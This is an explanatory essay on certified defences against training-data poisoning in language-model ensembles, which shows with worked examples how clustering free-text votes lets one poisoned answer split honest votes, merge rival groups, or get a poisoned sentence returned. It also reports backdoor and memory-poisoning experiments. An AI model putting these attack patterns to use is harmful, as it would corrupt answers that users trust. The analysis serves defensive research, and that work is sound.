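# Poisoning the clustering step when language models vote on free-text answers

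## Majority voting as a defence against poisoned training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. One family of defences trains many models on separate parts of the data, asks all of them each question and returns the answer that most of them give. Suppose eleven such models are asked "What is the capital of France?" One answers "Paris", another "It's Paris", another "France's capital Paris", and the other eight each use a different wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the first three wordings to illustrate how one meaning can take several forms. All eleven answers name the same city, but a program that compares them letter by letter counts eleven different answers with one vote each, so it finds no majority.

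Counting votes on free-text answers requires another program to decide which answers mean the same thing. An attacker who controls a few of the eleven models also controls some of the text this program reads. Those few texts might be able to split the honest votes, or get a malicious answer counted with the winning group and returned to the user.

### One example, one vote

Developers collect much of their training data from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes outsiders who leave corrupted material on the web for data-harvesting bots to collect, and others who send corrupted samples directly to a chatbot or spam filter that learns from its users. Some of these attacks make a model worse in general or change its output on one chosen input. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such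 as a particular phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough, at every size, to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples is therefore a better measure of what an attacker can do than their percentage of the data.

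Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence whose guarantee uses that unit. A hash function computes a number from each example's content alone, and that number assigns the example to one of N disjoint shards. Adding, removing or reordering other examples therefore cannot move it to a different shard. One model trains on each shard and casts one vote. Training has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed, which ensures that the same shard always yields the same model. The N models and the rule that combines their votes together form a partition ensemble.

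Inserting or deleting one example therefore changes only one shard. The other N − 1 shards stay the same, so their models and those models' answers do too. Editing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different shard. An attacker who makes at most k insertions and deletions thus controls at most k votes.

The guarantee is then a matter of counting. Call the winner's votes V₁ and the runner-up's V₂; the margin is V₁ − V₂. Each changed vote takes at most one vote from the winner and gives at most one to a rival. After k changes the winner still has at least V₁ − k votes, and no rival has more than V₂ + k. The winner stays ahead as long as

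V₁ − k > V₂ + k, that is, V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) state the rule in this form in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. Levine and Feizi tighten it slightly by breaking ties in a fixed order, so that a margin of 2k is enough if ties go to the current winner. A proof like this, showing that no poisoner with budget k can change a stated property of the output, is called a certificate.

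If eight of the eleven models answer Paris and three answer Lyon, the margin is 5 and the certificate covers two changed votes. Switching two votes from Paris to Lyon makes the count 6–5, and switching a third makes it 5–6. If all eleven models answer Paris, the certificate covers five changes, the maximum for eleven voters. But if they word that answer in eleven different ways and the program compares the text character by character, each version gets one vote, so the margin is zero and the certificate covers no changes.

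The defender usually cannot know whether the data have already been poisoned, and does not need to. If the margin on the current data is 2k + 1, every dataset within k changes of them gives the same winner. These include the clean dataset, provided the poisoner made no more than k changes. The certificate therefore guarantees the answer that the clean data would have produced. That answer may still be false, because models trained on shards the poisoner has not touched also make mistakes. The guarantee also covers each question separately, and Levine and Feizi allow the attacker to use all k changes afresh on every test input.

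Splitting the data lowers accuracy, since each model sees only a fraction of it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi split 60,000 images into 3,000 shards. The average shard model classified 49.54% of test images correctly and the vote 93.36%, and for half of the test images the vote was certified to withstand 509 insertions or deletions. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was much harder, with fifty shards giving 70.16% accuracy and a median certificate of nine changes. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used photographs in a thousand classes. A single model scored 52.53%, but accuracy fell to 35.92% with three shards and 18.29% with sixteen.

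Later work makes the same models harder to attack by adding a second round of voting between the two leading classes. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) describes a case with seven models in which one poisoned example overturns the plain majority, but the attacker needs at least two to overturn the run-off. With free text, a program must first group the answers to find the two leading ones, so the run-off inherits the grouping problem.

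The proof relies on the premise that a changed vote affects only the counts of the answer it leaves and the answer it joins. This premise is easy to overlook when the votes are class labels, but it may fail when a program groups free-text answers by comparing them with one another, since one changed answer can alter how it groups the unchanged answers.

### What the poisoner controls and what the poisoner knows

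As Ghitu and Wicker explain, the certificate assumes the worst case, in which an adversary who changes a single training point in a shard can set that shard's vote to anything. Real attacks are less efficient. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by pasting a black square on some training images and relabelling them. With 32 poisoned images among 1.28 million, the attack succeeded 70.27% of the time against a single model and 22.51% of the time against a vote of sixteen, even though a certificate from sixteen models can cover at most eight changes. Taking over one shard evidently required more than one poisoned image. With 384 poisoned images, the vote barely helped, and the success rates were 98.27% and 97.25%.

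A hash with randomly drawn weights also makes it hard for attackers to direct poisoned examples at a chosen shard, as Wang and Feizi point out. If the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues were spread evenly over fifty shards, each shard would get five. It is unknown whether five could affect a shard model. A model trained on one-fiftieth of the data may be easier to sway, but the gibberish attack failed with a hundred documents on all of Souly's pretrained models.

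The proof takes none of these difficulties into account. This matters more for free-text voting than for images, because an answer can be any string of words, possibly one chosen only to confuse the program that groups the answers.

Writing such a string takes information, but a poisoner acts before training, before anyone asks the question, and never sees the honest answers. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) studies committees of language-model agents in which some members may send any message, and distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A static adversary sends messages that do not depend on the honest members' messages in the same round, while a rushing adversary reads those messages before writing its own. Someone who poisons training data is a static adversary with an additional handicap, because they write training examples and must rely on training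 to turn them into the intended answer.

A certificate has to hold for every possible set of k changed answers, so it protects even against a rushing adversary, who reads the honest answers before choosing the poisoned ones. A vote that some crafted answer would overturn cannot be certified, but a poisoner who had to settle on the text months in advance may have had no way to find that answer. For example, an answer that exploits the difference between "Paris" and "Paris, on the Seine" has no effect if no honest model mentions the river.

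How much protection this blindness gives is uncertain. Ghitu and Wicker assume an adversary who knows the dataset, model architecture, training order and training settings. Such an adversary could train copies of the honest models and ask them the question, at considerable expense. A backdoor also lets the attacker choose which inputs to target, by adding the trigger to them. The vote also defends against this, because models trained on shards without poisoned examples never learned to respond to the trigger. Answers to short factual questions are also not hard to guess. In Xu and Ounis's protocol, the committee reached a decision on 72% of tasks against static adversaries and 64% against rushing ones, so seeing the honest messages made some difference. However, their agents were not shard models, and their adversaries did not have to act through training data.

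### Deciding that two answers mean the same

An equivalence test is a program that judges whether two answers, a and b, mean the same thing. The notation a ~ b means that the test judged them equivalent. Most equivalence tests are based on one of two ideas.

One way to group free-text answers is by entailment. Text A entails text B if the meaning of B follows from A. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the practice of grouping a language model's answers by two-way entailment, which requires each answer to follow from the other. Whether two answers entail each other depends on the question. In an example from *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" entail each other as replies to a question about who someone was, but hardly at all without the question. In practice, a model judges entailment.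 *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that handle images and text, asks a small language model whether the second answer follows from the first, asks again with the order reversed, and accepts the pair only if both replies are "Yes".

Answers can also be compared by their embeddings, which are vectors from a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) attaches the question to each answer before computing the vector, so that a one-word reply keeps its context. Two answers then count as equivalent if the distance or angle between their vectors is below a threshold, which someone has to choose.

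Sameness of meaning is transitive (if a means the same as b, and b the same as c, then a means the same as c), but the tests for it need not be. For example, if three embeddings in a plane point at 0, 30 and 60 degrees and the threshold is 40 degrees, the middle one matches both of the others, but they do not match each other. Strict two-way entailment is logically transitive, but a model's verdicts about it can be inconsistent. Under the prompt in *VISTA*, the judge should ignore differences in level of detail, so it might match "1998" with both "1 October 1998" and "12 May 1998" while rejecting the two dates as a pair. An answer like "1998" here is a bridge text. The clusterer, which turns pairwise verdicts or distances into groups, cannot satisfy all three verdicts. *HEDGE* (2025) links every accepted pair and groups all answers that are connected, directly or through other answers, so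 the two dates would end up in the same group.

Clusterers also group answers differently from people even without an attack. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared the groupings from several clusterers with those of a human annotator. Two versions of two-way entailment and one embedding method scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on indices where 1 is a perfect match.

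One clustering error that damages a vote is a split, in which the clusterer counts honest answers with the same meaning in separate groups. Farquhar and colleagues found a split after asking a model when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only the year. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so their clusterer separated them, a distinction they call "probably irrelevant" in that context. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) reports the same failure when one of two correct descriptions of mammals adds "like humans and dogs".

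An attacker can win the vote if the clustering step splits the honest answers into separate groups. Suppose an attacker poisons five of the eleven shards, so that the models trained on them answer Lyon while the six honest models answer Paris. If the answers are grouped correctly, Paris wins 6–5, as the certificate for a unanimous vote guarantees. But if the clusterer puts three plain Paris answers in one group and three that mention the Seine in another, the count is 3–3–5 and Lyon wins.

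A merge is the opposite error, in which the clusterer puts answers with different meanings in one group. Suppose five honest models answer Paris, three answer Lyon and three answer Marseille. If the clusterer merges Lyon and Marseille, the merged group beats Paris by six votes to five, even though no model gave that combined answer.

A merge can also put a poisoned answer in the winning group. The system has to pick a representative from that group, the member whose wording it returns to the user. For example, ten models might answer "Paris" and a poisoned one "Paris, but send official post to the ministry's new address in Lyon". If the equivalence test treats these answers as the same, their group wins 11–0, and a rule that prefers the most detailed member returns the poisoned sentence. A large margin does not prevent this capture of the representative, because the poisoned text is inside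 the winning group.

Attackers can exploit other fixed rules too. Xu and Ounis found an attack on the tie-break rule while auditing their own protocol. Eight honest agents had split 5–3 in favour of the verdict "insufficient", and two adversaries voted "support", which produced a 5–5 tie. The published tie-break order favoured "support", so the protocol certified the honest minority's verdict. The fix was four lines of code that refuse to certify any verdict leading by less than one vote. With this fix, the share of tasks the protocol decided when facing static adversaries fell by two percentage points.

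## Voting on exact phrases

The strictest equivalence test counts two answers as the same only if their text is identical. Ghitu and Wicker build their certificates for generated text on this test. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so an ensemble can vote on single tokens or on phrases. In token-level voting, the shard models vote on the next token, add the winner to the text and repeat, so every model must wait for the others before each new token. In phrase-level voting, each shard model writes m tokens independently. Every distinct string of m tokens is its own class, and the string with the most votes wins.

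### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker certify two properties of an output. The output is stable under a budget of k if no poisoner who changes k training examples can alter it in any way. It is valid if no such poisoner can turn it into one of the harmful outputs the defender listed in advance. Suppose a user asks an assistant how to clean a bathroom. A poisoner who makes the assistant recommend vinegar instead of baking soda breaks stability, but validity fails only if the answer becomes a listed harmful output, such as an instruction to mix bleach with ammonia.

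Levine and Feizi's margin rule certifies stability, but it is too conservative for validity, because the harmful phrase may be far behind the runner-up or have no votes at all. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, computes the validity radius of one target phrase, the fewest votes an attacker must move to make it win. The algorithm repeatedly takes a vote from whichever phrase is leading and gives it to the target. The leader drops to the level of the second phrase, then both drop to the level of the third, and so on until the target has overtaken them all.

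Throughout, ties are assumed to go against the attacker. If twenty models split 8–8–4 among three phrases, an attacker can change the output by moving one vote from the winning phrase to the one tied with it. To make the output a phrase that no model gave, the attacker must move six votes, three from each leading phrase. The new phrase then wins with 6 votes against 5, 5 and 4.

Now suppose the twenty votes split 12, 5, 1, 1 and 1. Changing the winner takes four votes, moved from the first phrase to the second (8 against 9). Making a new phrase win takes seven (5 against 7), since six would only produce a 6–6 tie. This is true of every phrase that received no votes, so the defender does not have to list all the ways of wording a harmful instruction. A phrase that one model has already given needs six more votes to win.

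These numbers apply when the twelve agreeing models also use the same words. Suppose they instead word the answer in five ways, which get 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 votes. The five-vote answer then wins without any attacker, and a new target phrase needs only four votes.

| How the 20 votes fall | Votes needed to change the winner | Votes needed to install a new phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 7 |
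| 5, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 different strings | 1 | 2 |

The second row describes the same opinions as the first. Its certificate is still correct, but it now protects an answer that only a quarter of the models gave.

Ghitu and Wicker also compared stability and validity under token-level voting. They split human preference data, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response, into twenty shards and trained a small language model on each. With OLMo-1B, a model of about one billion parameters, and up to five changed examples, the plain margin rule certified that the first token would stay the same on 70.21% of prompts. Targeted Partition Aggregation certified that the first token could not become the harmful one on 99.10%. The certified stretch of text averaged 1.44 tokens for stability and 19.34 for validity. The validity test used slightly less random sampling,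 which may explain some of the difference but is unlikely to explain a factor of thirteen.

### No merges, many splits

With exact matching, an answer's class is a pointwise label that depends only on the answer's own text, so no bridge text can merge two answers that differ. Changing one answer therefore cannot move any of the other nineteen to a different class. This is the condition the margin proof requires, so the certificate still holds.

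The poisoner also cannot change the answer returned from the winning group, since every member of that group is the same string. The poisoned answer that gave Paris and then redirected official post to Lyon would form its own group, with one vote. This protection covers only the tokens on which the ensemble voted. If a system voted on the first five tokens and then returned one voter's complete answer, a poisoner could copy the popular opening and add anything after it.

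A poisoned answer also cannot split the honest votes, because it does not affect how the program reads any other answer. Honest votes split because the honest models choose different words for the same thing. Ghitu and Wicker point out that when a phrase covers the whole output, the votes spread over a vast number of possible strings, which leaves weak margins and loose guarantees. They expect phrases of five to twenty tokens to work better.

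Even a single model can disagree with itself over a long text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a September 2025 experiment in which researchers gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the sampling temperature to zero, so the model always took its most probable next token. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

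An exact vote over these answers would be unanimous if they were cut off at 102 tokens, but at full length the winner would get less than 8% of the votes. The answers differed because of tiny numerical variations that depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Shard models also have different weights, so their answers would presumably start to differ earlier.

The certificate's proof assumes that a shard the poisoner has not touched gives the same answer every time. On an ordinary server the answer might vary, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines removed this variation by rewriting the numerical routines so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. For the certificate to hold exactly, an ensemble would need to make its answering repeatable in a similar way, in addition to the repeatable training that Levine and Feizi require.

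### A minority that repeats itself

Splitting helps a poisoner because honest models vary their wording and poisoned ones need not. Someone who writes training examples can put the same sentence in all of them. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, calls the result the consistent minority effect, and bounds how often honest answers match. Let p be the probability of the most common honest wording, and suppose that n honest models answer independently. The expected number of pairs with identical text is then at most

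n(n − 1)/2 × p.

With eighteen honest models and p = 1/1,000, this comes to about 0.15, so usually no two honest answers match. Two poisoned models that repeat one sentence would then beat all eighteen. In the proof, Sharma claims that a single adversarial answer is enough, but it would only tie with the honest answers, which have one vote each. Two is also the number in the table's last row and in Sharma's illustration, where two poisoned answers beat three differently worded honest ones.

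Sharma tested the effect on a company assistant that answers questions from stored memories. The attacker added one false policy entry to ten genuine ones. The assistant answered each question five times, each time from five entries drawn at random, and the system took a majority vote. When the vote compared exact strings, the false answer won in 14 of 15 scenarios. Sharma then had a language model label the same answers correct, malicious or neither, and counted the labels instead. The false answer won in two of the 15 scenarios. The clean answers were often admissions of not knowing, which the model phrased differently each time.

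The size of this gap is uncertain. The verdict count let the false answer through in 37.8% of 450 further trials, but Sharma did not repeat the string vote at that scale. The attack also went through the assistant's memory, so the result is evidence about counting answers, not about how easily poisoned training data can produce a fixed sentence. Labelling an answer malicious is also much easier for someone who already knows the right one.

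A defender who prefers no answer to a minority answer could return a phrase only when the models agree on it, but the system may then return nothing at all. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) two copies of a model on data from different sources. Both sources taught the model to end with a joke, but one also taught it to start with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". A rule that accepted only complete responses on which the models agreed returned nothing for any of 64 requests. This test was unusually hard because the unwanted prefix was the first word of nearly every response.

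Combining the models token by token got around the prefixes, but it could still fail when the sources used different wording. In another test by Narang and colleagues, one source introduced the joke with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:". Both sources taught a final marker, but a rule that gave each token only as much weight as both models gave it kept the marker in just 5 of 128 responses. When the rule also counted continuations with similar embeddings as agreement, the marker survived in 111.

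### Tools and refusals

Exact matching works well when each answer can be written in only one way. Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment tests agents, language-model programs that act by calling external software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each shard. The ensemble then voted on which tool to call. Models that choose the same tool must give the same name, so their votes cannot split over wording. Other fixed answer formats have the same advantage.

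The median validity radius was 249, close to the maximum of 250 for 500 voters. A poisoner would have to change at least 249 training examples, about 0.5% of the data, to compromise the median test case. Ghitu and Wicker counted every other valid tool call as harmful, which makes validity almost the same as stability here. A radius of 249 therefore means at least 496 of the 500 models chose the same tool.

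Even with this much agreement, the ensemble called the correct tool in only 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A version that used less compute, adjusting only the last three layers of each model, reached 54% with a median radius of 163. The full version took 150 seconds per call on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, though running the 500 models in parallel would remove most of that delay.

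The experiment scored only the choice of tool. Real calls often also contain arguments, such as the text of a search query or an email, which bring back the wording problem. All 500 models also started from the same pretrained model, so the certificate covers only changes to the 50,000 fine-tuning examples. Someone who poisoned the pretraining data could influence all 500 votes at once.

Refusals behave much like tool names. When Ghitu and Wicker voted on phrases of five tokens, with twenty shards of the preference data, later phrases in a response were more robust than earlier ones because the models had fallen back on stock sentences such as "I am sorry, I can't help you with that information." They report that the effect grows with the number of shards, because each model learns from less data. High agreement on phrases can therefore mean that the models have converged on boilerplate,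 and gives little reason to expect the same agreement on a factual question with a dozen natural answers.

### What an actual attack achieved

Ghitu and Wicker also ran a real poisoning attack. They altered a tenth of the preference data so that a model would bring up a chosen subject (immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla) whenever the prompt ended with "What do you think?". They measured success by how much more often the subject appeared than with a model trained on clean data. A single OLMo-1B model trained on all the data mentioned Tesla 48.9 percentage points more often. For an ensemble of twenty, the increase was 5.73 points, the largest for any ensemble they tested. With Qwen1.5-4B and immigration, the increase was 40.5 points for the single model and 2.90 for the ensemble. The ensemble did better in all 24 combinations of model, subject and sampling temperature.

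This test used token-level voting, so it is not evidence for voting on phrases. In a token vote, every model continues the same text and only has to agree with the others on the next token, so differences in wording don't accumulate. The certificate doesn't explain the fall either. With twenty models, it covers at most about ten changed examples, whereas poisoning a tenth of the dataset, spread throughout, would put poisoned examples in every shard. The fall may also be partly due to training length. Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each shard model for 250, so the shard models may have learned the trigger less well.

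One dishonest supplier could carry out an attack on this scale. Narang and colleagues argue that a budget counted in examples does not fit that case, because a corrupt source can poison everything it contributes. They instead train one model per supplier, so a dishonest supplier can affect only one model, provided the developer knows where each example came from.

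## Grouping answers by two-way entailment

Grouping answers by two-way entailment can bring together honest votes that exact matching splits across different wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced a short procedure for this grouping in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar and colleagues reused it. Both works measure how unsure a single model is by sampling several answers from it and checking how many meanings they cover. Their tests involved no attacker. A partition ensemble could run the same procedure on the answers of its N shard models and return an answer from the largest group.

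### The first-member rule

The procedure needs a classifier that reads two texts and gives one of three verdicts: "entailment", "contradiction" (the first text rules out the second) or "neutral" (neither). The classifier in *Semantic Uncertainty* is DeBERTa-large, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on human-labelled pairs of sentences. It reads the question together with each answer. The grouping then runs as follows:

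1. The first answer opens a group.
2. The program compares the next answer with the first member of each existing group, one group at a time, and gets a verdict in both directions.
3. If both verdicts are "entailment", the answer joins that group.
4. If it matches no group's first member, it opens a new group and becomes the first member there.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until every answer has a group.

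The algorithm compares each new answer with only the first member of each group. Farquhar and colleagues call this choice arbitrary, because any member would do if sameness of meaning is transitive. Comparing every pair of answers from 500 shard models would take 124,750 comparisons with two verdicts each, but if the answers form five groups, the first-member rule needs fewer than 2,500. Later work still uses the first-member rule, and *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) gives almost the same steps.

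### Where transitivity holds and where it fails

Ideal two-way entailment is transitive, so it divides all possible texts into separate classes. The grouping therefore does not depend on which member represents a class or on the order in which the answers arrive.

A trained classifier only approximates this relation. In an appendix to *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar acknowledge that their test sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so it is not strictly transitive and the groups might depend on the order of the comparisons. They report noticing no problems from this when they inspected the outputs.

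Some rules are not transitive even if every verdict is right. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues found that DeBERTa detected slightly fewer equivalent pairs than the larger language models they tried, so they relaxed the rule to match two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. One of the two verdicts can therefore be "neutral". "Paris, on the Seine" entails "Paris", and "Paris" is neutral towards "Paris, on the Seine", so the two match. "Paris" also matches "Paris, home of the Louvre". But neither of the longer answers entails the other, so they do not match, and "Paris" is a bridge text even though the classifier has made no mistake.

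The strict rule avoids this bridge because it doesn't match "Paris" with either longer answer, but it also puts three correct answers to the same question in three groups. A defender must therefore choose between a strict rule that splits honest votes and a lenient one that creates bridges.

### Why a pointwise label keeps the margin

The margin rule from the first section also holds for free text whenever each answer's group label depends on that answer alone. To prove this, let f be a function, fixed before anyone collects the answers, that gives every possible text a label. The vote count for a label L is the number of shards whose answer has that label.

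If a poisoner changes the answers of at most k shards, at least N − k answers stay the same, and they keep their labels because f labels each answer separately. The winning label can lose at most k votes and any other label can gain at most k, so the earlier count applies and a margin of 2k + 1 is enough to keep the winner the same.

This argument holds even if f is inaccurate. If f gave "Paris" and "Lyon" the same label, the vote would be useless for choosing between them, but the certificate for that label would still be correct. The certificate covers only the label, not the wording the user sees.

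An equivalence test that is transitive over all possible texts supplies such a function, because each text can be labeled with the class of everything equivalent to it. Finding no bridge among the eleven answers at hand is not enough, because a poisoner might replace one of them with an answer that forms a bridge. The test must also return the same verdict every time it is given the same pair. A language model that judges with random sampling, or on a server with numerical variation of the kind Thinking Machines measured, does not meet that condition.

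When the entailment test is not transitive, the group an answer joins under the first-member rule depends on which answers came before it. The step "their labels stay the same" is therefore false, so the proof fails there.

### One vote that holds a group together

In an example with eleven shard models, one answers "Paris", three answer "Paris, on the Seine", three answer "Paris, home of the Louvre" and four answer "Lyon". Under the lenient rule, if the plain "Paris" comes first, it opens a group, all six longer Paris answers match it, and the vote is 7–4. The margin of 3 appears to certify the result against one changed vote.

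Now the poisoner changes the model that said "Paris" so that it says "Lyon". The six longer answers don't change, but the answer that put them in one group is gone. The first answer about the Seine starts one group and the first about the Louvre starts another. Each group gets three votes, and Lyon wins with five.

Paris lost four votes when only one answer changed. A person sorting the answers by city would have counted 7–4 in favor of Paris before the attack and 6–5 in favor of Paris after it.

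| How the system groups the eleven answers | Before the attack | After one change |
|---|---|---|
| By city, as a person would | Paris 7, Lyon 4 | Paris 6, Lyon 5 |
| Lenient rule, plain "Paris" ahead of the longer Paris answers | Paris 7, Lyon 4 | Lyon 5, Seine 3, Louvre 3 |
| Lenient rule, a longer Paris answer ahead of plain "Paris" | Lyon 4, Paris with one detail 4, Paris with the other 3 | Lyon 5, Seine 3, Louvre 3 |
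| Strict two-way entailment | Lyon 4, Seine 3, Louvre 3, Paris 1 | Lyon 5, Seine 3, Louvre 3 |

In the table's last row, Lyon wins the vote under strict entailment even on clean data. The result in the third row depends heavily on the order of the answers. If a Seine answer comes first among the Paris answers, the plain "Paris" joins its group, the Louvre answers stay outside, and the vote is tied at 4–4. In a random order, the plain "Paris" comes before the other six Paris answers only one time in seven.

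A larger margin does not solve the problem. Suppose one model says "Paris", nine others each add a different detail and the last says "Lyon". With "Paris" first, the vote is 10–1, and a margin of 9 appears to withstand four changed answers. But if the poisoner changes "Paris" to "Lyon", the nine detailed answers split into groups of one, and Lyon wins with two votes. Even if all eleven models had named Paris, changing that one answer could leave eleven groups of one, all tied. So under this rule, only a unanimous vote ensures that one changed answer can't make the winner lose, and even then it could force a tie.

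These results come from arithmetic, not experiments. One counterexample is enough to prove that the 2k + 1 rule is invalid for this kind of grouping, but the results don't show how often real answers fall into such a pattern. It would be unusual for nine honest models to give nine different details, but much less unusual for them to split between two popular ways of elaborating the same answer.

In the eleven-model example, the poisoner only has to make one particular model give an ordinary wrong answer, without inventing a strange sentence or predicting what the honest models will say. The hard part is hitting the right shard. If the change lands on one of the six longer Paris answers instead, Paris still wins 6–5, so a poisoner who hits one of the seven Paris voters at random succeeds one time in seven. Drawing the hash weights at random, as described earlier, lowers the odds of the attack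 by making the right shard harder to target, but a certificate is supposed to hold for every choice of k shards.

### Matching any member

Another design lets an answer join a group if it matches any member. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which measures how varied the claims of language models are, builds groups one claim at a time under this rule. *VISTA* and *HEDGE* go further and put all linked answers in one group. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) does the same, explaining that its similarity test, a prompted language model, may not be transitive.

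Unlike groups formed by the first-member rule, linked groups do not depend on the order of the answers. In the eleven-model example, the vote is 7–4 in any order. But the groups still depend on which answers are present. Once the plain "Paris" becomes "Lyon", no link joins the Seine answers to the Louvre answers, and Lyon wins as before.

Linking also makes it easier to merge groups. Suppose eleven models are asked when BSkyB launched its digital service. Six say 1 October 1998, three say 12 May 1999 and two say 3 March 1999. No answer bridges these groups, and the correct date's lead of 3 votes seems large enough to survive one changed answer. The poisoner changes one of the six correct answers to "1999". Under the lenient rule, "1999" links to both 1999 dates, because each date entails the bare year and nothing contradicts it. The merged group then has six votes and the correct date has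 five.

One could defend this result because six models agree on the year, but a system that returned "12 May 1999" would be choosing a date that three models gave over one that five gave. Under the first-member rule, the poisoned answer merges the two dates only if it comes before both of them, whereas under the linking rule it merges them wherever it appears.

*HEDGE* adds a filter to stop contradictory answers from merging. If the filter checks every pair in a group, it will block this merge, because the two 1999 dates contradict each other. The program must then group the bare year with one of the two dates. Either way, the poisoned answer still influences the grouping, and the filter doesn't address the loss of an honest bridge such as "Paris".

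Smaller implementation choices can also create openings for a poisoner. To save time, *What and Whose Knowledge?* checks each claim only against the claims most similar to it. In a vote that did the same, a poisoner who controlled several answers could fill an honest answer's list of nearest neighbours with them, so that the program never compared it with the honest answers that mean the same. The paper also breaks up large groups afterwards with a density-based method, whose result in a vote would also depend on all the answers present.

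The pseudocode in *Propaganda AI* (2025) compares each new group leader with all later answers, and no step checks whether those answers already have a group. Read literally, this would let a later leader take members from an earlier one. Suppose the first answer is "1 October 1998", the second is a poisoned "12 May 1998", and the next nine are "1998". If the judge matches a bare year with a full date, the first leader collects all nine. The poisoned answer does not match the first leader, so it becomes a leader and takes the same nine, forming a group of ten with only one poisoned vote. An actual implementation may well include the missing check.

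### Which member the user sees

Strict entailment helps stop a poisoner from getting their answer chosen to represent a group. "Paris" does not entail the poisoned answer, which also redirects official post to Lyon, so a correct classifier keeps that answer out of the Paris group. Under the lenient rule, the poisoned answer joins the group because it entails "Paris", provided the classifier detects no contradiction. If it also comes first and the system returns each group's first member, the user gets the poisoned text after an 11–0 vote.

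Returning the most common exact wording within the winning group is safer and preserves one guarantee. If more than N/2 + k of the answers are identical character for character, they still form a majority after k changes. A repeatable classifier that matches every text with itself treats identical texts alike, so both the first-member rule and the linking rule keep these answers in one group. That group wins, and its most common wording is the one the models shared. The poisoner can add members to the group or merge other groups into it without changing the returned text.

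This guarantee holds for any equivalence test with those two properties, however poor its judgements are. But it adds nothing to exact matching. If one string has more than N/2 + k votes, all the other strings together have fewer than N/2 − k, so its margin already exceeds 2k. Entailment grouping helps most when no single wording has a majority, and the guarantee does not apply in those cases.

### How closely the groups match human judgement

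The damage that splits and bridges do in practice depends partly on how often the classifier is wrong. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar hand-labelled 300 answer samples from each of two question sets. Their two-way test agreed with the labels on 92.7% of the samples from TriviaQA and about 95% of those from CoQA, in which the answers come from a given passage.

Those answers came from one competent model running at moderate settings. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, which makes the output far more random, accuracy on 100 hand-checked judgements fell to 61%, and many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. The 92.7% figure may not hold for an ensemble, where a model trained on a small shard may write muddled answers and a poisoned model may write almost anything.

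*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compared two-way entailment with human grouping on whole sets of answers. GPT-4o-mini answered 131 questions 100 times each, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. The questions, such as one asking for the name of a continent, each had several correct answers. The paper measured how often the clustering method and the person agreed on whether two answers belonged together. When the answers had several meanings, two-way entailment agreed with the person on 84% of pairs if a language model judged entailment and on 85% if a smaller entailment classifier did.

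For some questions, the person had put all the answers in one group. On these, the language model grouped 80% of answer pairs together and the classifier 89%, splitting the rest. If 80% of all pairs share a group, the largest group must hold between about 80% and 90% of the answers. An ensemble of eleven unanimous models would thus lose one or two votes to splitting on average with the language model, or about one with the smaller classifier. That loss would be modest, since the vote could fail to find any majority without grouping.

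The estimate is probably optimistic for a partition ensemble. The questions have answers of a word or a few words, and all 100 answers came from the same model. Shard models learn from different data and may vary more in their phrasing. The benchmark also relied on one person's judgement.

Answers of different lengths cause many more splits. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Entailment classifiers gave these pairs a mean similarity of only 0.29. The mean was 0.27 for another 1,000 pairs, each made up of a full correct sentence and the bare name from the answer key. Hoche and colleagues attribute the low scores to training data made of complete, well-formed sentences, and to entailment,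 which runs in one direction and so does not test whether two answers state the same fact.

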